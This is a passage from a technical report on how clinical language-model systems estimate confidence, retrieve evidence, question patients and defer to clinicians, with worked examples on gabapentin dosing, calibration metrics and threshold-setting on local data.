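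The best test on real records, *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (Socrates, Wright and colleagues, 2025), asked GPT-4o to find drugs that older patients might be better off without. The model received the records of 92 patients who had visited a US emergency department in early 2022. For each of their 626 medicines, it first looked for a relevant criterion among 81 published reasons to stop a drug, then decided whether that criterion applied to the patient. Emergency physicians settled disagreements between the model and two medical students. The model was good at finding relevant criteria, but only 47% of its recommendations to stop a drug were correct.

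The researchers then withheld the predictions in which GPT-4o had stated the least confidence. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines the share of recommendations that were right with the share of stoppable drugs the model found. A perfect system scores 1. At the first step, the score stayed between 0.860 and 0.863. At the second, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, depending on how many predictions they withheld. Stated confidence gave some indication of which recommendations were wrong, but not nearly enough to make the remaining ones safe.

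A useful confidence score should have caught some of the errors. Ambiguous cases, including those with missing information, accounted for 39% of the errors. For example, GPT-4o recommended stopping a thiazide, a blood pressure drug, because of a possible salt imbalance, although it had no current blood results to show one.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A designer can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its sampling, and measure how often the answers agree. Singhal and colleagues did this with 41 sampled answers to each exam question. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but each extra sample takes as much computation as generating another answer.

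Socrates and colleagues sampled GPT-4o five times for each decision and took a vote, weighting each answer by its stated confidence. This worked somewhat better than stated confidence alone, with F1 scores for the recommendations between 0.62 and 0.73. Confidence in the recommendations never fell below 54.5%, even when they were wrong, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

That minimum is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it appears, because the model had only two options, to recommend stopping the drug or not, and the option with more weight always has at least half. Better evidence is that most of the scores were near the top of the scale while more than half of the recommendations to stop a drug were wrong. A 50% threshold would not have deferred any cases.

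Counting agreement is easy when the answers are letters or yes-or-no decisions. Replies to patients differ in wording even when they give the same advice. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the samples by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_k P_k \ln P_k,$$

where $P_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$. If ten differently worded replies all approve 1,800 mg of gabapentin, the entropy is 0, even if all ten overlook the woman's kidneys. If seven approve it, two ask for a kidney test and one advises against it, the entropy is about 0.80.

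Grouping the replies requires judging which ones mean the same thing, usually with another model. That judgement is delicate in medicine. "You may take 1,800 mg" and "you may take 1,800 mg if your kidneys are healthy" are close in meaning, but only the second would be a safe reply to the woman. Grouping them together would hide this important disagreement.

### Token probabilities and conformal sets

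A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the designer can read the probabilities of the letters A to D after running the model once. OpenAI doesn't reveal these probabilities for its reasoning models, so Machcha and colleagues had to leave those models out of their test of built-in reasoning. The probabilities are harder to interpret for free text, because a low value may only mean that the same advice could be worded in many ways.

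Conformal prediction turns the probabilities into a set of plausible answers. Take a question with four options: is the highest daily dose of gabapentin for this patient 700, 1,400, 1,800 or 3,600 mg? The designer first runs the model on past questions with known answers and gives each one a score,

$$s(x, y) = 1 - f(x)_y,$$

where $f(x)_y$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer $y$. A high score means that the model gave the correct answer little chance. With 99 past questions and a target of 90%, the designer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85. Every option that scores 0.85 or less, and so has a probability of at least 0.15, then goes into the set for a new question.

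The next table shows the result for three versions of the question, with invented probabilities.

| What the question states | 700 mg | 1,400 mg | 1,800 mg | 3,600 mg | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance is 39 mL/min | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1,400 |
| "Reduced kidney function" | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 700, 1,400, 1,800 |
| Nothing about her kidneys | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 1,800 |

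A simple policy is to answer when the set contains one option and otherwise to retrieve evidence or defer. In the second row, the system can use the three remaining doses to identify the missing fact and look it up. In the third row, the model answers 1,800 mg, which is too much if her clearance is actually 39.

MedAbstain used a second score, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the one being scored. In the middle row, this score is 0.44 for 1,400 mg, 0.74 for 700 mg, 0.94 for 1,800 mg and 1.00 for 3,600 mg. The designer again finds the cut-off from past questions.

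If new questions resemble the past ones, at least 90% of the sets will contain the correct answer on average. This average covers sets of all sizes, so one-option sets can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose that 60 of 100 questions get a one-option set, and that 10 of the 100 sets miss the correct answer. If all ten misses fall among those 60 questions, the model is wrong on 17% of the questions it answers, although the guarantee holds. Other conformal methods directly control the overall error rate on the questions the model answers.

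Machcha and colleagues used 30% of their questions to find the cut-offs and tested the sets on the rest, also with a 90% target. Questions with larger sets had lower accuracy and more abstention, so set size ranks questions by risk of error to some extent. Adding an abstain option enlarged the sets, probably in part because the extra option takes probability from the others and can enter the set itself. Removing key details had a small effect, which has no such mechanical explanation. It looks more like the third row of the table, where the model assumes the usual case when details are missing.

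### Classifiers on hidden states

As a model writes, each layer passes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, to the next. A designer can train a small classifier to predict the right answer, or the chance of an error, from these hidden states. The training requires a model with open weights and a set of labelled cases, and the clinic has to repeat it for each new task.

*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, which introduced the guided deferral system, compares this signal with stated probability on real reports of spinal MRI scans. The researchers tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, a model based on Meta's Llama 2, to say whether each of three kinds of narrowing was present at each of six levels of the spine. They trained the classifier on 360 of these present-or-absent labels and tested it on 540 others.

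| Signal | F1 score | Average calibration error | Area under the accuracy–rejection curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.988 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.997 |
| Mean of the two | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.997 |

The last column is the average accuracy on the remaining cases as the system defers more and more of those it is least sure about. It depends on accuracy and ranking, but not on whether the probabilities are correct. Averaging the two signals leaves it almost unchanged but raises the calibration error from 0.01 to 0.14. A clinic that defers the least certain 5% of cases could use either signal, but one that applies a threshold calculated from costs should use the classifier alone or recalibrate the average first.

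These are good results for a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, but they come from 100 reports and an old model, and the task is narrow, with fixed labels. Training a classifier on spinal reports doesn't teach it about other subjects, such as gabapentin doses.

### When the positive cases are rare

About 95% of the labels in the spinal reports were negative, and this makes the average calibration error of 0.01 misleading. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into $M$ bins by their stated probability. In each bin $m$ it compares the mean prediction $\bar h_m$ with the share of cases that were actually positive, $\bar y_m$. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

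$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\bar h_m - \bar y_m\right|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of cases in the bin and $n$ the total. When most cases are negative, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest bin.

The next table shows this with 1,000 invented findings, of which 50 are positive.

| Predicted chance | Findings | Mean prediction | Actually positive | Gap | Weight in ECE | Adjusted weight |
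|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 900 | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.705 |
| 25–50% | 40 | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 0.04 | 0.103 |
| 50–75% | 20 | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0.02 | 0.089 |
| 75–100% | 40 | 90% | 55% | 35 points | 0.04 | 0.103 |

The expected calibration error is only 3.2 points, although every prediction above 25% is at least 30 points too high. If the system answers the findings in the top and bottom rows and defers the rest, it will make 36 errors on 940 findings, half of them on the 40 findings it called positive.

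Another common measure, the adaptive calibration error, uses bins with equal numbers of cases, but that doesn't help. With ten bins of 100 findings, nine would contain only the well-calibrated negatives, and the average would again be 3.2 points.

The remedy proposed in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* is to blend the usual weights with equal ones:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{Imb}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left[(1-\gamma)\frac{|B_m|}{n} + \frac{\gamma}{M}\right]\left|\bar h_m - \bar y_m\right|.$$

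Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the ordinary measure, and setting $\gamma = 1$ counts every bin equally. The researchers chose 0.3, which raises the error in the invented example from 3.2 points to 9.4. On the real spinal reports, it raised the hidden-state classifier's error from 0.01 to 0.08.

The adjusted figure depends on $\gamma$ and on the number of bins, and it gives more weight to bins that may contain only a few cases. It is useful as a warning, but a clinic should still look at the separate bins, especially those on either side of its threshold.

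### Do altered exam questions say anything about clinical work?

Someone taking a multiple-choice exam can normally assume that one of the listed answers is right. A model that picks one of three wrong answers may be making the same assumption, but the woman's portal message doesn't come with a list of answers. A clinic therefore can't use the abstention rates in MedQAbstain, MedAbstain and CLEAR to determine how often its own system will fail to abstain.

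Altering the questions is useful because models now get nearly all of the originals right. The top score on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard in April 2026 was 96.5%, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. The remaining errors are too few for studying abstention. Removing the correct answer also makes it clear that the model should abstain, whereas the right choice in real care is often debatable.

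Part of the objection is testable. If the exam format caused the overconfidence, the overconfidence should shrink as the material becomes more realistic. In CLEAR, the models abstained least on the JAMA cases, which describe real patients, though CLEAR altered the answer options in those cases too. The deprescribing study used real records and no altered options, and GPT-4o was still far too confident. This result makes it hard to dismiss overconfidence as a product of exams, but it covers only one model from 2024 at one hospital, so it provides little evidence of how large the problem is with current models.

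For newer models, the most relevant test is RadLE 2.0, from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the results. Sixteen models and a panel of radiologists diagnosed 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and could answer "I don't know". A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 989 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

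Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, almost equal to the radiologists', but did not rank first on this score. The research team says several models would have scored much better if they had withheld more answers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying which cases to hand to a radiologist. Open models and those with special medical training answered nearly everything and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. The team has not yet published a full paper.

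Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, published on 1 October 2026, tested twenty models on summaries of 900 synthetic patients. The models could flag one dangerous condition to the clinician, and the benchmark counts a flag as an escalation if it names a serious condition.

| Model | Serious cases it failed to escalate | Benign cases it escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
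| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

GPT-5.2 chose "I need assistance" in only a fifth of the JAMA cases, but it failed to escalate just 2% of the serious cases in this test. The tests differ in many ways, but one plausible explanation is that models report danger to the patient more readily than doubt about their own answers. If so, a designer might get more useful deferrals by asking the model whether the case could be dangerous as well as how sure it is of its answer. Even the strongest models did poorly on some conditions, with GPT-6 Astra missing 11 of 25 pancreatic cancers.

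Cortico Health Technologies, which builds clinical software, ran this benchmark, and some of the ranked models helped to make it. Cortico drafted the rules with Claude Opus 5.5 and checked them against reference judgements written by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The scoring also leaves out cases where the summary didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer, and in an earlier audit models gave unsafe answers to those cases nearly twice as often. The models also had to give a probability for each diagnosis, but Cortico did not score how well calibrated those probabilities were.

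## Retrieving evidence or asking a question before deferring

When the confidence score is low, the gabapentin draft may be wrong, but the score doesn't show why. Before deferring, the system should work out what information is missing and whether it can get it.

### Finding out what is missing

| What is missing | Matching action | In the gabapentin message |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Retrieve documents | How the highest dose depends on kidney function |
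| A fact in the record | Retrieve record entries | Her last creatinine and its date |
| A fact only the patient has | Ask | Whether the drug already makes her dizzy |
| Clinical judgement | Defer | Whether better pain relief would justify more dizziness |

The system drafts a reply and sends it if its confidence passes the threshold. Otherwise it identifies what is missing. If that is clinical judgement, it defers to a clinician at once. If not, it retrieves evidence or asks a question, then writes and scores a new draft. If the draft still falls short after a fixed number of rounds, the system defers and gives the clinician whatever it has found. Researchers have tested parts of this loop, but none of the studies below tests all of it.

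The model can identify missing information itself, but Machcha and colleagues found that models do this poorly. A fixed rule is safer for well-understood problems. For example, ordinary software can require a recent creatinine result for every dosing question about a drug that the kidneys clear, regardless of the model's confidence in its draft answer.

It also helps to check whether the document library covers the question. Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025) built such a check for women's health in *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*. Starting from questions that a language model had generated from obstetrics and gynaecology guidelines, they trained a small network to score each new question. The score, called energy, is low for questions similar to the generated ones and high for others.

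The hardest test questions kept the form of an in-scope question but moved it to another specialty, such as by replacing the uterus with the prostate. With a threshold that accepted about 95% of in-scope questions, the energy score accepted 23.5% of these altered questions. An ordinary two-class classifier accepted about a third. Comparing each question with its nearest neighbours in the library worked almost perfectly on unrelated questions but much less well on the altered ones.

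The energy score is available before the model writes anything, so it takes less computation than sampling several answers. But it measures only whether a question fits the library's subject. The gabapentin message would easily pass if the library contained drug labels, and the model's answer could still be wrong.

### Retrieving when the model is unsure

Searching before every answer takes time and can do harm, because irrelevant passages can distract the model. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, let the model draft an answer first and search only if the draft looks uncertain. For a draft $\hat a$ of $T$ tokens in reply to a question $q$, they define the uncertainty as

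$$u = -\frac{1}{T}\log P(\hat a \mid q),$$

where $P(\hat a \mid q)$ is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token in turn. Dividing by $T$ stops long answers from looking uncertain merely because they are long. If a draft has four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99, $u$ is about 0.015. The researchers tried thresholds of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, so even this draft would trigger a search.

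Their reasoning is that retrieval is worthwhile only when

$$P_{\text{ret}} \cdot P_{\text{gen}} > P_{\text{param}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the chance that the search finds the right passages, $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the chance that the model then answers correctly, and $P_{\text{param}}$ is its chance of answering correctly without searching. If the search succeeds 80% of the time and the model uses good passages correctly 90% of the time, retrieval gives a 72% chance of a right answer. A model that is 85% likely to be right without searching should skip the search. The condition doesn't account for deferral, so searching can be better than answering unaided but worse than sending the message to a prescriber.

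Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five sets of general-knowledge questions, none of them medical. The 72-billion-parameter model matched the reference answer 39.8% of the time when it always searched, and 40.3% when a trigger with a threshold of 0.01 let it skip the search for about three questions in ten. The trigger made almost no difference to the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, so its main benefit was fewer searches. On one set, though, the larger model did better with no search (25.4%) than with a standard search every time (22.9%).

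The researchers also tried asking a model directly whether a search was necessary. The smaller model output "yes" for 0.1% of the questions, although searching every time raised its accuracy from 22.8% to 35.8%.

Like other confidence signals, the trigger fails when the model is confident but wrong. If the model assumes the patient has healthy kidneys, it won't search, though the creatinine rule would still catch the draft.

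A single search may also not be enough. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced i-MedRAG, a method that searches in rounds. In each round, the model writes one or more queries, and a retrieval system answers them from medical textbooks and reference articles. The model reads those answers before writing the next queries. After the last round, it answers the original question.

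One exam question used to test i-MedRAG describes a man with bladder cancer whose ears are ringing a week after chemotherapy. It asks how the drug that caused the ringing works against the tumour, without naming the drug. After one ordinary search, GPT-3.5 replied that it could not determine the answer. With i-MedRAG, it first searched for the drug's mechanism, which returned nothing useful, then for side effects, and then for which bladder cancer drug causes hearing loss. The third search returned cisplatin, and a fourth returned its mechanism. Deferring after the ordinary search would have sent a doctor a question that the model could answer with a few more searches.

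The benefit depends on the kind of question:

| Model and exam questions | No search | One search | i-MedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MedQA | 65.0% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 64.7% | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU-Med | 72.9% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Med | 77.2% | 78.1% | 78.4% |

(The paper's text gives 75.0% instead of 73.6% for Llama on MedQA.) On MMLU-Med, which consists mostly of simpler questions about medical knowledge, accuracy levelled off or began to fall after one or two rounds. The cost rises in proportion to the number of queries. The best number of rounds varied with the model and the questions, so a designer has to find it by testing.

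i-MedRAG runs every round whether or not the model is already sure, and the model must answer at the end. To use it in the loop above, a clinic would have to add a confidence check after each round and a way to defer after the last one.

### Asking the patient

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) studied how models question patients, using simulated consultations made from exam questions and 140 dermatology cases. The model under test received the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It could then question a patient simulated by GPT-3.5, which replied with facts selected from the case. The researchers tested Llama-3 (8B and 70B), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old.

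When a prompt told the models to ask a question or give an answer at each turn, their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they answered immediately from the same starting facts. In most cases they asked nothing. The results for GPT-3.5 on the exam-based cases show both the loss and a partial remedy:

| What GPT-3.5 had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and complaint, no questions allowed | 45.6% |
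| The same facts, with the option to ask | 42.2% |
| The same facts, with a separate confidence check before each question | 50.2% |
| The whole case | 55.8% |

In the version with the check, the model wrote down its reasoning about what it knew, then rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this three times, and if the average rating was too low, it asked another question. Li and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best, so the 50.2% is probably a little optimistic. Even so, asking questions recovered only about half of what the model lost by starting without the full case.

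The written reasoning helped mainly by improving the questions. In one consultation, the model noted that the patient had listed current medications but had not mentioned any liver disease or allergies. It rated itself "Somewhat Unconfident" and asked about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. A designer can therefore use the confidence rating to decide whether to ask a question, and pass the written reasoning to the component that writes it.

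Part of the drop in accuracy came from the growing transcript. GPT-3.5 often repeated questions that the simulated patient could not answer. When the researchers removed the repeats and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above the version with no questions. When they set a fixed number of questions for every patient, accuracy fell if that number was too high. So a clinic's system should block repeated questions, give the model a short summary instead of the raw conversation, and limit the number of questions.

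The simulated patient could also report physical examination findings, which a patient at home usually can't do. MediQ therefore shows little about whether a model can tell which questions to ask the patient and which to look up in the record. It also scores only the number of questions and the final answer, so a low score could reflect poor questions or poor reasoning about good replies. *ALFA* (2025) separates the two by using the same Llama-3.1-8B model for the confidence check and the final decision, and changing only the model that writes the questions.

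### Choosing between asking and deferring

Neither i-MedRAG nor MediQ lets the model hand a case to a clinician. In Yang and Wu's three-option experiment, a model could decide, defer to a clinician, or request an item from a list of hidden evidence. After a request, it had to decide or defer. The experiment used 50 synthetic patients, each at four levels of evidence, for a total of 200 situations.

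The models' first choices were very different:

| Model | Decided | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two models disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. In 45 of them, Qwen asked a question while the other two decided. Some of the difference may come from the settings, since the researchers switched reasoning off for GPT and left the other two at their providers' defaults. A clinic that replaces one model with another should still expect its workload to change, even if it keeps the same prompt.

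Yang and Wu then checked whether Qwen asked useful questions. In each of the 105 situations where it asked and some information was still hidden, they compared the item it chose with one drawn at random from the same list.

| Result after one more item | Item Qwen chose | Random item |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | 71 (67.6%) | 60 (57.1%) |
| Decided correctly | 46 | 40 |
| Decided wrongly | 25 | 20 |
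| Deferred | 34 | 45 |
| Accuracy among decisions | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Qwen's own choices led to 11 more decisions than the random draw did, six more right and five more wrong, so its decisions were no more accurate. The numbers are small, and the increase in decisions is only borderline significant. The random draw matched Qwen's choice in 24 of the 105 pairs. In the other 81, Qwen's choice led to a better result 16 times and a worse one 16 times, counting a deferral as worse than a right decision but better than a wrong one.

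The researchers also gave Qwen the same 200 situations with only two options, to decide or to abstain.

| | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong decisions | 32 | 30 |
| No decision | 63 abstained | 67 deferred, 25 asked when nothing was left |
| Coverage | 68.5% | 54.0% |
| Selective risk | 23.4% | 27.8% |

With three options, Qwen avoided 14 of the 32 wrong decisions it had made with two, by deferring or by finding the right diagnosis. But it also lost 43 of the 105 right ones. At least 12 of the 30 wrong decisions it made with three options were new, in cases where the two-option version had been right or had abstained. Selective risk rose, although withholding more answers should normally lower it.

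With the illustrative penalties used earlier (100 for an error and 8 for a deferral, which includes the clinician's own mistakes), the two policies incur almost the same penalty per case, 18.5 and 18.7. This calculation counts abstentions and unanswerable requests as deferrals and adds no penalty for asking questions.

When all the evidence was available, the three-option policy made two wrong decisions in 50 cases instead of nine. But in 25 of those cases, Qwen ended by asking for something that did not exist. A real system would need a rule for handling such requests, and the result would depend on that rule. Sending them to a clinician would be safe but would add many deferrals.

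The synthetic data include the correct diagnosis for each patient but not the correct action. The comparison therefore counts a deferral as a rescue whenever the model would have been wrong, even if a clinician would have made the same mistake, and counts a right diagnosis from a quarter of the evidence as a success, even if it was a lucky guess that no careful doctor would have acted on. To label the right action, researchers would need to know how well clinicians do on the same incomplete cases, or have a panel of clinicians judge each one. The random-item test and the two-option comparison cover only Qwen, so they don't show whether Gemini or GPT asks more usefully.

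### Waiting for more of the conversation

A system that listens to a consultation can get a missing fact by waiting until somebody mentions it. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a model on conversations from emergency medical care to do this. Paramedics ask the questions, and the model suggests a diagnosis when it is ready. The researchers use "deferring" to mean this temporary abstention, not handing the case to a clinician, since one is already in charge.

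The training conversations were labelled with a final diagnosis, but not with the point at which it could first be known. The researchers estimated this point using another model that diagnosed from partial conversations. They chose the earliest point after the opening exchanges from which at least 75% of that model's sampled answers were correct, and remained so until the end of the conversation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to wait until that point before diagnosing, then refined its behaviour with rewards for early, accurate and stable diagnoses.

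The reward for accuracy was 1 for a correct first diagnosis, −4.5 for a wrong one and −1.5 for never giving one. Based on these rewards alone, giving a diagnosis is better than never giving one once it is about 55% likely to be right. That threshold may be acceptable for a suggestion to a paramedic at the scene, but it would be far too low for sending a dose to a patient.

On 60 transcribed emergency simulations, the trained model's first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5, which the researchers only prompted, reached 82.8%, and GPT-6 Sol reached 75.0%. On 69 conversations from history-taking examinations, the trained model reached 51.2%, Claude Opus 5 reached 53.6%, and GPT-6 Sol reached 48.8%. Of the three, the trained model had the fewest wrong or withdrawn diagnoses after its first commitment.

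One clinician with emergency medical training read the same 60 simulations step by step. The clinician's first diagnosis was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the model. By the end of the conversation, the clinician was right in 90% of cases and the model in 80%, so the clinician evidently learned much more from the rest of the conversation.

The clinician then reviewed the model's suggestions, with the correct diagnoses visible, and rated 35 of the 60 sets helpful, 5 neutral and 20 harmful. Wrong predictions were the main reason for 11 of the 25 neutral or harmful ratings. The other 14 came from bad timing, or from the model never giving a diagnosis or changing one it had given. These are one person's judgements in hindsight, but they suggest that usefulness depends on much besides accuracy.

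### When new text raises confidence but not accuracy

Every extra round adds text to the prompt, and the model may treat that text as support for its answer even when the text is wrong. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested this with 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. They used six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Meditron3-8B, Phi-4, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

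| Pages in the prompt | Mean accuracy | Mean calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4% | 0.168 |

With only the incorrect page, the models did worse than a coin toss. Their accuracy was 49 points lower than with the correct page, but their average confidence was only about five points lower. A confidence threshold couldn't compensate for this. When the models answered only the quarter of questions they were most confident about, their accuracy fell by another two points on average.

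The models were prompted to answer from the supplied text, so some of these errors came from following instructions, but retrieval systems often use similar prompts. The text also came from ordinary web pages. A hospital's library should contain fewer false statements, though its sources can be out of date.

Swapping the order of the two pages changed between 11% and 25% of the answers, depending on the model. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes if the correct page came first and no if it came second, with almost complete certainty both times.

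Han and colleagues tried to repair the confidence score by training a classifier to estimate $r$, the chance that an answer is confidently wrong. They combined it with the model's confidence $c$:

$$s = (1-\alpha)\,c - \alpha r.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an answer with 99% confidence and an $r$ of 0.8 scores 0.095, while one with 85% confidence and an $r$ of 0.1 scores 0.375, so the system would prioritize the less confident answer. When the models saw only the incorrect page and answered about a quarter of the questions, accuracy averaged 33 points higher with this score than with confidence alone. But the researchers trained a separate classifier on labelled examples of each arrangement of pages, and a clinic wouldn't know in advance whether its system's search had returned only wrong pages.

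Repeated scoring also gives a wrong draft more chances to pass, even if the documents are sound. Suppose a wrong draft has a 10% chance of scoring above the threshold by luck. If the system scores it once before searching and again after each of three searches, and the scores are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is 34%. Scores for the same case will usually be similar, so the real figure should be lower, but a threshold chosen for first drafts can still be too low for fourth drafts.

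### How to test for false confidence

A tester needs cases with known answers and a record of the draft and its confidence after every round. The most informative cases passed the threshold only after the system had retrieved evidence or asked a question. If the clinic tolerates an error rate of up to 8% on any draft, these answers should be wrong less than 8% of the time as a group. An average over all cases could hide a failure because it includes the many easy drafts that the system would have sent without retrieving or asking anything.

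The tester should also repeat the run with useless text, such as an irrelevant document or a randomly chosen fact. If this pushes drafts over the threshold almost as often as the real evidence does, the confidence score depends more on the presence of text than on its content. Several random draws for each case would give a more reliable result than the single draw Yang and Wu used.

Planted errors test the opposite problem. The tester can replace the current drug label with an outdated one, or the woman's creatinine of 2.0 with an old value of 0.8. If the old result still has its date, a good system should detect that it is out of date and look for a newer one or defer. If the tester has also changed the date, the system can't fairly be expected to detect the error, and the test only shows how much harm a bad record could do.

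Reversing the order of the documents needs no labelled answers, so a clinic can also do it with live messages, running the model once with each order and deferring whenever the two answers differ. This doubles the computing. The check would have caught the cholesterol answer, but it would miss a case where every retrieved document contains the same mistake.

A tester can check for over-deferral by making the system answer the cases it chose not to answer. Ge and colleagues forced a diagnosis at every step of a conversation and counted the model's choice as correct if it waited when that diagnosis was wrong or committed when it was right. Their trained model chose correctly 79.3% of the time on the emergency simulations and 61.8% on the history-taking conversations. The same measure would work for deferral to a clinician if the tester also had clinicians answer the deferred cases. Otherwise,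 the system would get credit for deferring cases that the clinicians also get wrong.

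## Setting a threshold on local data

Raw confidence scores are seldom calibrated, so a clinic has to check them against its own data. It can run the system on past cases, have clinicians mark the drafts, and count the errors at each confidence level.

### Ranking cases and choosing a cut-off

Suppose the clinic takes 1,000 consecutive portal messages about drug doses. The whole system, including any retrieval, drafts a reply to every message, even those it would normally defer. Clinicians who can't see the confidence scores mark each draft right or wrong. The clinic then sorts the messages from most to least confident and counts the errors from the top down. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. The next table shows five points on an invented curve.

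| Confidence cut-off | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate among the last 200 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 1 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.97 | 400 | 3 | 40% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 0.94 | 600 | 9 | 60% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 0.85 | 800 | 37 | 80% | 4.6% | 14% |
| None | 1,000 | 107 | 100% | 10.7% | 35% |

A clinic with an error limit of 2% would choose 0.94, the lowest of these cut-offs that keeps selective risk under the limit. A clinic whose staff can take only 200 of every 1,000 messages would have to choose 0.85 and accept a selective risk of 4.6%. No cut-off meets both limits, so a clinic with both would need a better model, a better confidence signal or more staff.

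The last column is there because the cost rule applies to each draft separately, while selective risk is an average. With the 8% threshold from the gabapentin example, the clinic should let the model answer messages between 0.94 and 0.97, where it is wrong 3% of the time, and defer those between 0.85 and 0.94, where it is wrong 14% of the time. If the clinic mistakenly used 8% as a limit on selective risk, it would let the model answer about 900 messages, including 100 on which the model is wrong about a third of the time.

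### How many cases are enough

The 1.5% error rate in the table is probably too low, because the clinic chose the cut-off using the same cases. It should fix the cut-off at 0.94 and test it on 1,000 new messages. If the model answers 600 of them and gets 12 wrong, the error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 3.5%, so the clinic has not shown that the true error rate is within the 2% limit.

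Even a test with no errors leaves some doubt about the true error rate. If that rate were 1%, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Zero errors in 300 cases therefore gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, with 95% confidence. More generally, the bound for zero errors in $n$ cases is about $3/n$.

The next table uses the same one-sided bound to show how many errors a clinic can find and still conclude that the error rate is below 2%. The last column gives the chance that a model with a true error rate of 1% passes.

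| Answered cases checked | Most errors allowed | Chance that a model with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 22% |
| 600 | 6 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% |

A model with a true rate of 1.5% is also within the limit, but with 600 answered cases it would pass only about one time in five. To show that a model meets a 2% limit, a clinic therefore needs either a model with a true rate well below 2% or a great many labels.

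Raising the cut-off means the model answers fewer cases, which makes its error rate harder to estimate precisely. Two errors in 200 answers is a rate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. If the clinic changes the cut-off after a failed test, it needs a new set of cases for the next test, since repeated attempts on one set would eventually pass by luck.

These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) point out in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* that standard methods can fail when the data contain groups or repeated measurements. If the 600 messages came from 200 patients who wrote three times each, and errors within a patient had a correlation of 0.5, the messages would carry only as much information as 300 independent ones. The interval would widen to about 0.7% to 4.3%. The simplest remedy is to sample one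 message per patient.

### Scoring each cut-off by its cost

A clinic can also assign a penalty to each error and each abstention, then choose the cut-off with the lowest total penalty, instead of naming an error limit. Swaminathan and colleagues did this in their 2024 work on record extraction, using pathology reports from Stanford Hospital. Their models were logistic regressions on word and phrase frequencies, not language models. Each one estimated the chance that a report contained a particular fact, such as a diagnosis of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The model recorded "yes" if the estimate was above an upper threshold and "no" if it was below a lower one. It abstained if the estimate fell between them, and a person read the chart.

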